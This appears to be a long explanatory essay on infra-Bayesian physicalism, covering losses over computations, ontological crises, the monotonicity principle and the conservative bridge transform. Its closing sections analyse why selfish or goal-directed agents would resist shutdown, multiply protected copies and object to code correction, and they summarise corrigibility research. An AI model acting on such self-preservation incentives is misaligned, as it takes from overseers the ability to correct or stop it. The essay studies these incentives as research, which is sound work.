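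The claim that physicalist agents use functional decision theory is true for the standard problems but not in general. An agent using the naive counterfactual would follow the updateless ideal in both of Kosoy's problems, but she and Appel gave up that counterfactual so that the agent could learn.

Kosoy defends this choice by arguing that no agent can be expected to do well in every decision problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of functional decision theory, gave the example of a problem that rewards agents for choosing the alphabetically first option. Failing at that problem doesn't make an agent irrational, so a theory needs some criterion for which problems are fair. Kosoy thinks the criterion should exclude problems that no agent could learn to solve, and suspects that someone could prove an impossibility theorem about them. The critic thought learning agents should find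 a way to solve such problems anyway.

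## What can an agent value if its losses are defined over computations?

An agent's goal can stop making sense when its theory of the world changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states that its model of the world contains. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which is easy to state in terms of moving atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum theory that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer evaluate a state of the world. An agent told to make paperclips has the same problem if it comes to believe in quantum fields, because paperclips don't appear in the laws of quantum fields.

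AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal is to maximise a reward that it observes directly, and its observations mean the same whatever physics it believes in. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and the reward is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

Another option is to fix the physics in advance. The article *ontology identification* describes an agent called AIXI-atomic that considers only universes made of classical atoms. It tries to make as much diamond as possible, which it measures by counting carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. As it collects evidence of quantum effects, its simplest remaining hypothesis becomes that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe that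 contains this computer and is indifferent to diamonds in ours.

### Translating between theories

De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one, which the agent can evaluate as before. The best translation lets each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. In a toy case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns there are five positions. A computer search found a translation that matches each end with the corresponding old end and divides the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

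Kosoy and Appel considered giving every hypothesis a map from its physical states to a fixed vocabulary of value, such as one that describes the world in terms of paperclips. They rejected this because the map is a kind of bridge rule and brings back the same problems. As with the towel over the camera, a hypothesis that already defines paperclips needs few extra bits to add that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red. Acausal attackers could also exploit the map by writing a description of our world in the vocabulary of value somewhere easy to read.

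De Blanc's translation doesn't have quite the same weakness, because the two models determine it and it adds nothing to the length of a hypothesis. But the method is for Cartesian agents, because it compares models partly by what they predict the agent will observe and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change.

### Value as a property of computations

Kosoy and Appel define the agent's loss over the computations that physics realizes. The loss L(y, α) doesn't depend on the physical state x, and the bridge transform gives the agent beliefs about pairs (y, α) under any physics. The loss therefore stays defined when the agent adopts a new physical theory, though the amount it expects may change. The agent can also care about things it never observes, such as a stranger's suffering, if they correspond to computations.

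A reader asked why the theory needs physical states if the loss ignores them. Kosoy replied that they matter for the prior, which should favour simple theories of physics, although it might be possible to reformulate the theory without them. She also said that the physical states aren't what solves the problem of changing ontologies. The theory solves it by taking pairs (y, α) as the correct ontology, but other goals still have to be translated into that form.

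Defining losses over computations rules out some preferences. Filan asked whether an agent could want chairs if the world turned out to be classical and sofas if it turned out to be quantum. Kosoy said that in some sense it could not, because a computationalist sees no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. Filan then compared a quantum universe that contains a simulation of a classical one with a classical universe that contains a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that the loss function can't really distinguish them. She said people may find this objectionable or liberating, since it removes the question of whether something is "only" a simulation.

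It also removes AIXI-atomic's indifference to our diamonds. Even if a computer made of classical atoms were simulating our universe, a physicalist agent would value the simulated diamonds as much as any others.

### A selfish agent

A selfish agent starts with an ordinary loss L(d) for each destiny d. Kosoy and Appel convert this into a physicalized loss in three steps:

1. List the experienced histories. Each is a history that meets the two conditions of the fair counterfactual, followed by an action that G takes on that history in every member of α.
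2. For each experienced history, find the highest loss of any destiny that continues it.
3. Take the lowest of these numbers.

In symbols, with ha for a history followed by an action,

Lphys(y, α) = min over experienced ha of (max over destinies d that continue ha of L(d)).

Suppose an agent opens a door, finds a red or a green room, and then stays or leaves. In a green room, its loss is 0.1 if it stays and 0.5 if it leaves. In a red room, its loss is 0.9 if it stays and 0.6 if it leaves.

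| Where the world runs G | Worst continuation of each experienced history | Physicalized loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the door only | Open: 0.9 | 0.9 |
| At the door and in a red room, where it leaves | Open: 0.9; open, red, leave: 0.6 | 0.6 |
| At the door and in a green room, where it stays | Open: 0.9; open, green, stay: 0.1 | 0.1 |
| At the door and in both rooms | Open: 0.9; open, red, leave: 0.6; open, green, stay: 0.1 | 0.1 |

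In the first row, the program stops early, so the agent assumes the worst outcome that was still possible. When the world runs a single copy to the time horizon, as in the second and third rows, the physicalized loss equals the ordinary loss of that copy's destiny. In the last row, the better-off of two copies determines the loss.

Kosoy and Appel call the definition somewhat arbitrary. It satisfies the 2021 theory's monotonicity principle, which requires that loss never rise when more computational facts become manifest. Kosoy said a sum over programs could also satisfy the principle, but that taking the minimum seemed less extreme.

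### States that nobody observes

The second construction covers agents that care about something they can't see. Suppose an agent upstairs wants a lamp in the cellar to be on. It can press a switch or wait, and the bulb may work or fail. A program T takes the lamp's current state, the agent's action and the condition of the bulb, and returns the lamp's next state. A separate rule specifies what the agent observes in each state, which here is the same whether the lamp is on or off.

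The sequence "lamp off, press, bulb works, lamp on" counts as a real history if the agent has experienced the part it can see, the observations follow the rule, and T returns "on" for these inputs in every member of α. As before, the loss is calculated by finding the worst continuation of each real history and taking the lowest result.

For this agent, the lamp is on if the world realizes the right output of T. A working lamp realizes that output under any hypothesis in which the lamp would be different if T's output were different. In another version of the construction, T doesn't take the agent's action as an input, so the agent can influence the lamp only through links in its hypothesis between the outputs of G and T.

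### An agent that wants gliders

Kosoy and Appel's third construction is for an agent whose goal concerns a whole world with known rules. Their example is the Game of Life. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid and returns to its original shape every four steps.

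Suppose the agent's loss is 0 if a glider exists at some time after the start and 1 otherwise. A program T takes a 3-by-3 block of cells and returns the state of the centre cell one step later. Take a block that contains this glider, with # for a live cell:

```
. # .
. . #
# # #
```

The centre cell is dead and has five live neighbours, so it stays dead. The world has computed that cell if and only if T returns "dead" for this block in every member of α.

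After one step, the glider changes shape and fits in the 3-by-3 block one row lower. The states of those nine cells depend on a 5-by-5 block at the start. If the world realizes all nine outputs of T, a glider certainly appears in a patch of 34 cells, so the loss is 0. If it realizes only eight, the agent assumes the worst about the ninth cell, even if that breaks the rules of the game. The loss is then 1, unless the world computes a glider somewhere else.

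A patch is a finite set of cells at particular times, and their states. It must include every earlier cell that could have influenced one of its cells. A patch passes if, for each of its cells and each earlier time, running the rules forward from that time gives the cell's recorded state in every member of α. To follow a glider through a full cycle of four steps, a patch needs an 11-by-11 block at the start and 285 cells in total. Each passing patch is scored by the highest loss that any way of filling in the rest of the grid would give, and the overall loss is the lowest of these scores. A patch that covers only the starting moment passes automatically, which is why the loss in this example ignores gliders that are there from the start.

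Under this definition, once the world has computed one glider for one step, an agent that wants to maximise the number of gliders at that step has nothing left to gain. A patch can be anywhere on the grid, and every glider of this shape needs the same nine outputs of T, so a patch with a thousand such gliders, all far apart, also meets the definition.

This would be hard to avoid by changing the formula, because extra copies don't change the manifest facts. A longer simulation can realize further facts once some cells depend on more than one glider, so a different definition might be able to count them.

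### The diamond maximizer

*Ontology identification* presents the diamond maximizer as an open problem. The task is to write a program, with no limit on computing power, that turns as much of the physical universe into diamond as possible. An agent that discovers nuclear physics should presumably conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and keep making diamonds. The article calls this step utility rebinding and gives no formula for it.

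The designers of a physicalist agent choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond, and this theory plays the part that the rules of the Game of Life played above. They might choose a classical theory and define diamond by its physical and chemical properties, or a quantum theory and define it by molecular structure. A history that contains diamonds is real if the world realizes the computation that simulates it. The agent can come to believe in a completely different fundamental physics and still apply the same test, so it doesn't need to rebind anything. Kosoy and Appel point out that two definitions may agree in our universe and differ in others, and they think there is no single right choice.

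The designers therefore have to decide in advance some questions that an agent able to rebind its goal could decide later. One example, from *ontology identification*, is carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Whether it counts as carbon depends partly on what the agent values. A theory without neutrons can't express the difference, so an agent that uses it will never care about it.

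It is also unclear how closely the world must match the chosen theory. A theory that defines diamond is likely to be approximate, but the bridge transform tests whether physics encodes a program's exact output. Kosoy and Appel suggest using Knightian uncertainty for whatever the theory leaves unspecified. One reader asked what evidence there is that this turns rough models of physics into usable loss functions. The question seems reasonable, since Kosoy and Appel only outline the method.

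Even if the method works, it may not produce the diamonds that the original problem requires. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist paperclip maximizer wants the world to run computations that simulate a universe with a lot of paperclips. If the theory describes paperclips or diamonds only coarsely, simulating them may take far fewer resources than making them. Simulation would take more resources under a very detailed theory, and making a real diamond might then be the most efficient way to realize the computation.

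Kosoy and Appel don't know how to handle stochastic theories, which give only probabilities for what happens next. A program that calculates those probabilities returns the same answer whichever outcome occurs, so running it doesn't make any particular history real. Giving the program a string of random bits as an extra input would make each possible history a separate computation. But the definition would then have to specify which strings count, and an agent that judges the world by its best history would have an incentive to pick the luckiest one.

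### The same values in a human and an AI

A Cartesian loss function is defined over the agent's own actions and observations. A person sees through eyes and acts with hands, while an AI might receive camera images and send signals to motors. Their loss functions take different inputs, so it isn't clear what it would mean for them to be the same function. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* argues that researchers need to define what it means for two agents to have the same values in order to state the alignment problem formally. Physicalist loss functions all take pairs (y, α) as input, so two agents have the same values if they have the same loss function. Kosoy and Appel expect this to make it easier to transfer a loss function from a user to an AI.

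A selfish loss refers to the agent's own source code, so "maximise my own happiness" is a different function of (y, α) for each agent, while "maximise Alice's happiness" is the same for all of them. An AI that copied Alice's selfish loss and put its own code in place of hers would pursue its own happiness. The AI and the user also have to agree on which facts are manifest, or they could share a loss function and still disagree about how well things are going.

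It is less certain that human values fit this form. Kosoy and Appel think human preferences are not substantially different from a preference for diamonds. Most of what we value involves people and social interactions, so they imagine a loss function based on a "theory of people" implicit in our brains. Kosoy told Filan that one could treat a whole society, with its people and their interactions, as a computation, and prefer some of these computations to others.

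A critic doubted that humans have one fixed theory of this kind, arguing that people switch fluidly between different ways of describing the world when they make value judgements. The critic thought that combining these takes philosophical work that may never be finished, so the loss function may never have a definite set of entities to refer to. Kosoy replied that what she values seemed rather clear to her, and that if she cares about people, her values must come with some model of what a person is.

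Her reply makes it plausible that such a model exists, but the model may not be definite enough to serve as a program. *Ontology identification* compares asking how much chimpanzees matter to asking whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Chimpanzees have many but not all of the parts of a human mind, and people who know the same facts about chimpanzee brains can still disagree about how much to care. A theory of people precise enough to be a program would have to give an answer, and it is hard to see how that answer could already be implicit in an undecided person's brain.

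## Why did the 2021 theory make more computation always better, and how was this changed?

The 2021 bridge transform never rules out that the world runs a given program, so an agent that plans for the worst case gains nothing by preventing that program from running. Under the resulting constraint, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, an agent's loss can't rise when more computational facts become manifest.

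### How downward closure constrains the loss

Suppose that a program P simulates a person in pain, and that an agent's loss is 1 if P is realized and 0 if it isn't. If the world displays P's output on a screen, P is certainly realized and the loss is 1. If nothing in the world depends on P, the worst-case expected loss is still 1, rather than the 0 we would expect. This is because the transform is downward closed, so for every contribution in which α leaves P's output open, it contains another in which α is smaller and P is realized. Every option therefore has the same loss, and the agent's wish to avoid the pain doesn't affect its choices.

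Something similar happens with any loss L. Define

Lmax(y, α) = the highest value of L(y, α′) over all subsets α′ of α that contain y.

Kosoy and Appel prove that L and Lmax have the same worst-case expected value under any downward-closed belief. For any contribution in the belief, we can move the mass on each α to the subset of α with the highest loss. The result is also in the belief, because the belief is downward closed, and its expected L equals the expected Lmax of the original contribution. The worst case for L is therefore at least as bad as the worst case for Lmax. It can't be worse, because Lmax is never smaller than L.

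A larger α means fewer facts are manifest. It also has more subsets, so Lmax can only rise or stay the same as α grows. In the example, Lmax is 1 whether or not P is realized. A wish for a program to run is unaffected. If the loss is 1 when a pleasant program is unrealized and 0 when it is realized, Lmax equals L.

The proof applies to the transform Br(Θ) itself. Before the agent evaluates a policy, it also discards every pair that violates the fair counterfactual, and the remaining set may not be downward closed. A smaller α can make more of the agent's histories real, and its program G then has to agree with the policy on those histories too, so some contributions the proof relies on may be missing. But this doesn't restore the wish to avoid P if P is unconnected to G, because fixing P's output doesn't make any more of the agent's histories real.

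Kosoy illustrated the principle for a reader with an agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The universe can run the agent's program on either, both or neither, and the principle requires

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both)

L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

The agent can prefer either color, red or green, but it can't prefer seeing nothing to seeing red. If it already has a copy in a green room, it can't object to another copy in a red one. The reader asked whether the principle sets a baseline to which the agent's own values are added. Kosoy said that the principle is only an inequality, and that an agent may have any loss function that satisfies it.

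Under the 2021 theory, an agent that cares about the whole world always ranks the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome. Creating another world with no causal connection to this one can never make things worse, whatever happens in that other world. A selfish agent ranks its own death as the worst outcome.

### Worlds worse than nothing

Most people can imagine a world so full of suffering that it would be better if it didn't exist. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged in 2021 that preferring such a world not to exist seems coherent, and that they weren't sure what to think. They offered four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility.

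The first response was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors didn't need to be physicalists, and it took many centuries for people to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. Describing people might then require a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, perhaps with an added rule for which of several copies a person will experience being. This could explain why people have preferences that the theory excludes, but it doesn't help an AI that is supposed to act on those preferences, because the AI's loss function still couldn't express them.

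The second response was that something is wrong with the formalism. Kosoy and Appel mentioned a simple way to avoid monotonicity by keeping only the largest sets of manifest facts that the transform allows, but they expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.

The third was that an agent has no past experience of its own death, so if its prior is open-minded, it will give some probability to an afterlife. It will then rank death above the worst possible outcome, and what looks like a preference for death over suffering could be a belief that death isn't the end. If so, we would expect people who are certain that death is final to deny that any life is worse than death, which seems doubtful.

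The last response was to accept the principle and its odd consequences. In support, one reader suggested that people evolved an intense aversion to certain kinds of suffering because the aversion usually helped them survive, and that a preference for not existing was a side effect. Even if this is right, people could still endorse the preference after learning where it came from.

When another reader asked how the theory could describe humans, Kosoy said that she didn't know and offered some further guesses. One is that the universe can run only a finite number of computations, so a painful one may take the place of a valuable one. An agent that values only good computations would then avoid bad ones as a waste of that capacity, but it would be indifferent between a torture chamber and an equally large pile of rocks. A stranger guess is that we are confused when we think hell is worse than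 death, because perhaps only a person's best-off future copy matters and a "dead copy" is always available. About a year after publication, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

Kosoy and Appel also asked how much harm the principle would do in practice. They imagined a user whose goals concern a cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life, and an AI that learns the user's loss function but acts on its physicalized version, which is monotone. They argued that the result would be close to optimal for the user in all probable scenarios. The AI would choose wrongly if its only options were the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but it would face this choice only if something had already gone terribly wrong. It might also choose wrongly if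 it created several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, though it would usually have no reason to create them.

Kosoy and Appel did find one reason it might. An AI serving several users could try to satisfy them all by making a separate world for each. Alice's world might then contain things that Bob considers atrocities, and the AI would underestimate how bad this compromise is for Bob. Kosoy and Appel said the argument needed more careful analysis because they could easily have overlooked other failures.

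The argument seems reasonable for an AI that already has very good options, since it would rarely gain anything by causing suffering. It is weaker when suffering is a by-product of something useful, because a monotone AI would have no reason to make even a small sacrifice to avoid that suffering.

### Does worst-case reasoning lead to the same result?

*infra bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* argues that the problem isn't specific to physicalism. In its example, an infra-Bayesian agent can create a person and torture him for a hundred years, and if it does, a child gets an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks. In the worst case, the quarks already contain an enormous number of copies of this person undergoing exactly this torture, but no copies of the child enjoying the ice cream.

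The argument depends on the moral assumption that the badness of torturing identical copies grows more slowly than their number. For example, if badness grew as the square root of the number of copies, going from one copy to two would add about 0.41 to the badness, while adding one more to a million would add only 0.0005. With enough copies already in the quarks, the new torture adds less badness than the ice cream is worth, so the agent accepts the deal. The assumption seems natural to many people, and physicalism makes a stronger one, since further copies of a computation don't change the manifest facts at all.

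A respondent replied that monotonicity follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated anywhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism allows this because doing so gives the theory good mathematical properties when the agent adopts a more detailed description of the world. The respondent conjectured that these properties matter for learning, but nobody knows whether they are necessary.

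Evidence can correct some of an infra-Bayesian agent's pessimism. In an example from another exchange on the same page, an agent in a room with an unbroken chair soon learns that something is keeping the chair intact, so it has no reason to break it. But evidence can't rule out the torture in the quarks. Although an agent can discover that a program is running somewhere, it can't search every part of the universe at every scale to confirm that the program isn't running.

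Another commenter objected to using worst-case reasoning in environments that someone has deliberately made terrible. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with five options per question scores 20% on average, so a student who deliberately gets every question wrong would do better if someone scrambled their answers. Likewise, random sabotage should improve a world designed to maximise suffering, but an agent that expects surprises to be harmful might leave that world alone. The commenter suggested measuring outcomes relative to the state that random disturbances eventually produce, so that in the worst case things would move towards that state rather than towards hell, but didn't know how this would affect the existing proofs.

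### Hypotheses that allow a program not to run

Kosoy later found a way to remove the monotonicity principle and described it in a short note, which she and Ogren developed into their 2025 article. The idea is to define directly which beliefs about manifest facts are acceptable. They call such a belief a computationalist hypothesis. It is an ultracontribution on pairs (y, α) that meets two conditions:

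1. It puts mass only on pairs in which y is a member of α.
2. For every map s from Γ to Γ, if we take a contribution in the hypothesis, replace each y with s(y) and delete the mass on pairs where s(y) is not a member of α, the result is also in the hypothesis.

Suppose there are three computational universes, 1, 2 and 3, and the hypothesis allows all the mass to be on the pair (1, {1, 2, 3}). Physics then encodes nothing that distinguishes the three, so the second condition requires the hypothesis to allow (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}) as well. But a hypothesis can allow (1, {1}) and nothing else, because physics then encodes which universe is right. So an agent can't be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 unless the world computes 7 × 9.

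The conditions resemble those in the definition of the bridge transform, but a hypothesis that allows a set α doesn't have to allow smaller sets too. A hypothesis can therefore rule out a program being realized.

It still can't do this arbitrarily. Suppose that under the hypothesis, the world runs a program P if and only if another program Q outputs 0. If α left open whether Q outputs 0 or 1, the second condition would let us change Q's output without changing α. The hypothesis would then allow either output without any change in whether P runs, which contradicts the assumed link between P and Q. So Q must be realized. If Q has more than two possible outputs, it may be only partly realized, since physics needs to encode only whether the output is 0.

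Ogren and Kosoy also prove that averaging computationalist hypotheses with prior weights, or keeping only the contributions they share, gives another computationalist hypothesis. They consider this weak evidence that the concept is natural.

### The conservative bridge transform

An agent still has to turn a theory of physics into beliefs about manifest facts. The 2021 transform, which Ogren and Kosoy renamed the liberal bridge transform, allows possibilities in which more is realized than physics requires. The conservative bridge transform, CBr, starts from the liberal one and removes those possibilities.

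To identify these, it uses what Ogren and Kosoy call the information order. One contribution is below another if we can turn the first into the second by moving mass from sets α to larger sets, or by adding mass, without changing y or x. A contribution is maximal if no other contribution in the transform is above it. In a maximal contribution, as little is realized as the hypothesis allows.

The construction has three steps:

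- Keep only the maximal contributions in Br(Θ).
- Apply every map s to them, as in the second condition above, and add the results.
- Add all mixtures and limits of these contributions, and everything that can be made from them by removing mass.

The second step is needed because the maximal contributions alone might not meet the second condition. The third step makes the result an ultracontribution. Removing mass is harmless here because it doesn't move any mass to a smaller α.

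For a blank screen and a program r that outputs 0 or 1, the liberal transform allows α to be {0, 1}, {0} or {1}. The conservative transform allows only {0, 1}, so r is certainly unrealized. If the screen displays r's output, r is certainly realized under both transforms. Kosoy describes the new rule as a postulate that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

This changes the decision about the torture and the ice cream. Suppose an agent can press a button that makes a computer simulate both. If the agent doesn't press it, nothing in the world depends on either simulation. The agent's loss is 1,000 if the torture is realized, plus 1 if the ice cream isn't.

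| Choice | Worst-case loss, liberal transform | Worst-case loss, conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Don't press it | 1,001 | 1 |

With the liberal transform, the torture may be realized even if the agent doesn't press the button, so it presses for the ice cream. With the conservative transform, it doesn't press.

Ogren and Kosoy prove three main results about the new definitions. The first applies the liberal transform to a belief about pairs (y, α), treating each α as if it were a physical state. The belief is a computationalist hypothesis exactly when it meets the first condition and the transform allows each α, treated as physics, to have that same α as its manifest facts. The 2021 theory required the transform to return exactly the original belief, a stronger condition that forced the belief to include every smaller set.

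Second, the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis once we drop the physical states. Third, applying the transform to a computationalist hypothesis and then dropping the physical states gives back the same hypothesis. The liberal transform has a similar property, but it always adds the smaller sets. So every computationalist hypothesis, including those in which particular programs don't run, comes from some description of physics.

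The change also lets a selfish agent average its loss over its copies. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel's selfish agent had to judge an outcome by its best-off copy. If an agent's loss is 0.1 in a green room and 0.6 in a red one, it can now assign a loss of 0.35 to having a copy in each, and so prefer having only the copy in the green room.

### What the new transform gives up

With the liberal transform, making a hypothesis more specific never adds a possibility. Ogren and Kosoy show with a small example that with the conservative transform it can. There are two computational universes, 1 and 2, and only one physical state. The broad hypothesis allows everything, so under the conservative transform, physics encodes nothing and α is {1, 2}. The narrow hypothesis allows only universe 1, so α is {1}, a possibility the broad hypothesis excluded.

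An agent that doesn't know the output of a program r is certain that r isn't realized. If it adopts a hypothesis on which r outputs 1, it becomes certain that r is realized, although its description of the physical world hasn't changed. If the agent loses 1 when r is realized, its worst-case expected loss rises from 0 to 1, even though narrowing a set of possibilities normally can't make the worst case worse.

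One could defend the second verdict with Kosoy and Appel's point that an agent's memory physically records what it knows. But this defense implies that a description of the world with a single physical state was incomplete, and that the agent was wrong to be certain that r was unrealized.

The same problem arises in the earlier example of a memory chip hidden behind a blank screen. When the agent finds the chip, it has to go from being certain that r is unrealized to being certain that r is realized. The liberal transform avoids this kind of reversal.

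The conservative transform begins with the same step as the simple workaround from 2021, which Kosoy and Appel expected to spoil learning. The later steps ensure that the result is a valid hypothesis, but they don't restore compatibility with more detailed descriptions. Ogren and Kosoy don't prove that an agent can learn well with the new transform, and they name the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Nobody has shown that learning fails either, so the 2021 concern remains unresolved.

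Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects something true about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't, and she expects this to limit what anyone can guarantee about the agent's performance.

In the button example, suppose that the agent's hypothesis has Knightian uncertainty about whether some unseen matter encodes the torture. The conservative transform keeps that possibility, because no larger α is available in a world where the matter does encode it. The worst-case loss for not pressing is again 1,001, so the agent presses. Suppose instead that the agent has two separate hypotheses, with a weight of 0.1 on the one in which unseen matter encodes the torture and 0.9 on the one in which it doesn't. Not pressing then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,001 + 0.9 × 1 = 101, and the agent doesn't press.

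The 2025 theory makes it possible for an agent to act on a wish to prevent suffering, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Whether it does depends on how its prior treats the parts of the world it can't see, and the agent can't settle that question by observation.

### Simulated minds that suffer

An AI that tries to predict people in great detail might end up simulating them, and the simulated people might suffer. Ogren and Kosoy call this problem mindcrime and argue that physicalism handles it by default. To a physicalist agent, it doesn't matter in itself whether a computation runs in a human brain, on a distant supercomputer or in the agent's own reasoning. An agent that wants to prevent a certain kind of suffering therefore has the same reason to avoid causing it in its own thoughts.

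This argument requires the 2025 version of the theory. Under the monotonicity principle, running a painful simulation can never increase the agent's loss, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. If the simulation provides a useful prediction, the agent has a reason to run it.

With the conservative transform, the agent can weigh the value of the prediction against the harm, and it may learn enough from rules of thumb to avoid the full simulation. The designers still have to decide how much a partly realized computation counts. If only complete realization counted, an agent might simulate almost all of a person's experience and leave some trivial detail uncomputed. But the agent could hardly think about people at all if every partial fact counted in full.

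Ogren and Kosoy also warn that fear of mindcrime may interfere with learning, since an agent that refuses to run certain programs can't find out what they do. They suggest that designers may need to make the agent slightly more willing to take the risk, for instance by having it ignore any mindcrime committed on one trusted computer.

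## Would such an agent accept being shut down?

Kosoy and Appel treat an agent as dead once nothing it would do next affects the state of the universe. Shutting down an agent with source code G therefore means ensuring that the universe runs G on the history so far but not on any longer history.

It doesn't matter which machine runs G. Turning off one computer doesn't shut down the agent if another gives G its next observation. Cutting the agent's link to the outside world doesn't shut it down either, because the chips still record what G returns. A pause isn't a shutdown either, because it doesn't interrupt the agent's history. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss switching off machines, but their definition implies these results.

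### What a selfish agent loses

Suppose that a selfish agent has reached a certain history and only two destinies continue it. One has a loss of 0.2 and the other a loss of 0.9, and the agent's next observation determines which one it gets. The 2021 loss, which judges an outcome by the best-off copy, gives these results:

| What happens after the shared history | Loss |
|---|---|
| The operator switches the agent off | 0.9 |
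| The agent reaches the bad ending | 0.9 |
| The agent reaches the good ending | 0.2 |
| The operator switches one copy off and another reaches the good ending | 0.2 |
| One copy reaches each ending | 0.2 |

For such an agent, being switched off is as bad as the worst outcome that was still possible. Kosoy and Appel write that "this weighs against getting the agent to shut down if it's selfish". In this example, the agent would resist shutdown for even a 1% chance of the good ending, because that chance lowers its expected loss from 0.9 to 0.893.

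The agent never loses by having another copy, and it doesn't mind the end of a copy that isn't the best off. If it were certain that one copy would reach the good ending, it would have no selfish reason to keep a second one running, but it will rarely be certain. If each copy independently has a 60% chance of the good ending, the expected loss is 0.48 with one copy, about 0.31 with two and about 0.24 with three. The agent therefore has a reason to protect every copy and make more, which would make it harder to shut down.

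### Backups and successors

The same definition covers backups and modified versions of the agent, although Kosoy and Appel don't work through these cases either. Two machines that give G exactly the same inputs count once, so switching one off makes no difference to the agent. A backup that nobody ever runs doesn't help the agent, because the stored file doesn't depend on what G would return next.

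If someone runs a backup, it can replace the copy that stopped. Suppose an operator saves the agent at noon, switches it off at one o'clock and restarts it from the noon file. The history has two branches from noon, one of which stops after an hour. If the other reaches the good ending, the loss is 0.2, and the missing hour doesn't increase it.

Whether a successor counts as the same agent depends on its outputs. If everyone knows that a rewritten program returns the same action as G on every history, running it counts as running G. A retrained program that acts differently is not G, even if it has all of G's memories. A selfish agent could therefore object to having its code corrected as strongly as to being deleted. Learning doesn't cause this problem, because G takes the whole history as input and its code stays the same.

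### When the agent cares about something else

The loss function for an agent that wants gliders doesn't mention G. The agent loses nothing just because its own program stops, but it may need to keep running to get its gliders. Suppose its loss is 0 if the world computes a glider and 1 otherwise. The agent has a 95% chance of making this happen if it stays on, and someone else has a 60% chance if it doesn't. Shutdown then raises its expected loss from 0.05 to 0.4, so it resists. If the operator offers to replace it with a program that has a 97% chance of success, it accepts. A selfish agent would care about that offer only if the new program still realized G.

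Staying on helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so AI safety researchers call it a convergent instrumental goal. Physicalism doesn't remove the incentive to stay on. An AI is corrigible if it cooperates with people who try to correct or stop it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an article on the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats avoiding convergent instrumental goals as a central aim of corrigibility.

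Some agents have a direct stake in staying on even though their goals seem to concern only the outside world, such as the agent that wants the lamp in the cellar to be on. Its loss counts only sequences of lamp states that the agent has lived through, so once the operator switches the agent off, sequences that extend past that moment don't count. The loss is then calculated for the worst case, in which the lamp is off from that moment, even if the lamp stays on for years. Kosoy and Appel mention a version that leaves the agent out of the rules for the lamp, which might avoid this, but they don't define it in full.

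This seems to be an accident of the definition, but in practice a designer who chose this loss because it was about lamps would get an agent that also valued its own survival.

### What the 2025 revision permits

Without the monotonicity principle, designers can give a selfish agent a loss of, say, 0.3 if its program stops after the shared history. The agent would then rather stop than reach the bad ending.

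The agent may still refuse to stop when the operator asks. If its chance of the good ending is p, staying on has an expected loss of 0.9 − 0.7p. This is below the 0.3 loss for stopping when p is more than about 86%, so a confident agent would resist. Setting the loss for stopping at 0.1 would solve this, but the agent would then prefer being off to any possible ending and would switch itself off at the first opportunity.

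The revision also allows the loss to be averaged over copies. If the average counts only how each surviving copy's life ends, an agent with one copy at each ending has a loss of 0.55. Shutting down the worse-off copy before it reaches its ending would reduce the loss to 0.2. Such an agent would welcome some shutdowns and might refuse to let anyone copy it.

The agent might also stay on because of copies of itself that it can't see. Suppose that stopping has a loss of 0.3 if no copy survives, and that continuing leads to an ending with a loss of 0.5. The agent then prefers to stop. But if it has Knightian uncertainty about whether a hidden machine is running another copy to an ending with a loss of 0.9, its choice changes. In the worst case, stopping leaves only the hidden copy, for a loss of 0.9, while continuing gives an average loss of 0.7 across the two copies, so the agent stays on.

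A designer could make these choices with the new definitions, though Ogren and Kosoy don't propose them. The revision lets a designer write a loss function under which shutdown is acceptable, but it doesn't supply one that makes an agent stop on request and otherwise do its work.

### The shutdown problem for Cartesian agents

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2015) studied that task for Cartesian agents in *Corrigibility*. Their AI has one goal for normal operation and another for shutdown, and pressing a button should switch it from the first to the second. They wanted the AI to tolerate attempts to shut it down, not to deceive or manipulate its programmers, to repair its safety measures or at least report when they break, and to make sure any successors it builds are corrigible too.

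If the AI is scored by whichever goal the button selects, it tries to cause or prevent the button press, depending on which goal offers the higher expected score. One fix adds a compensating term to the score, so that the AI expects the same score either way. The AI then has no reason to interfere with the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to build successors that obey it.

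The problem arises again in physicalist form, even under the 2021 theory. Monotonicity compares only outcomes in which programs have the same outputs, and G's output differs depending on whether the agent obeys an order or resists it. Designers could therefore assign a loss of 0.1 to every destiny in which the operator orders the agent to stop and it obeys. Obeying would then lead to a loss of 0.1 at worst, so a selfish agent would obey.

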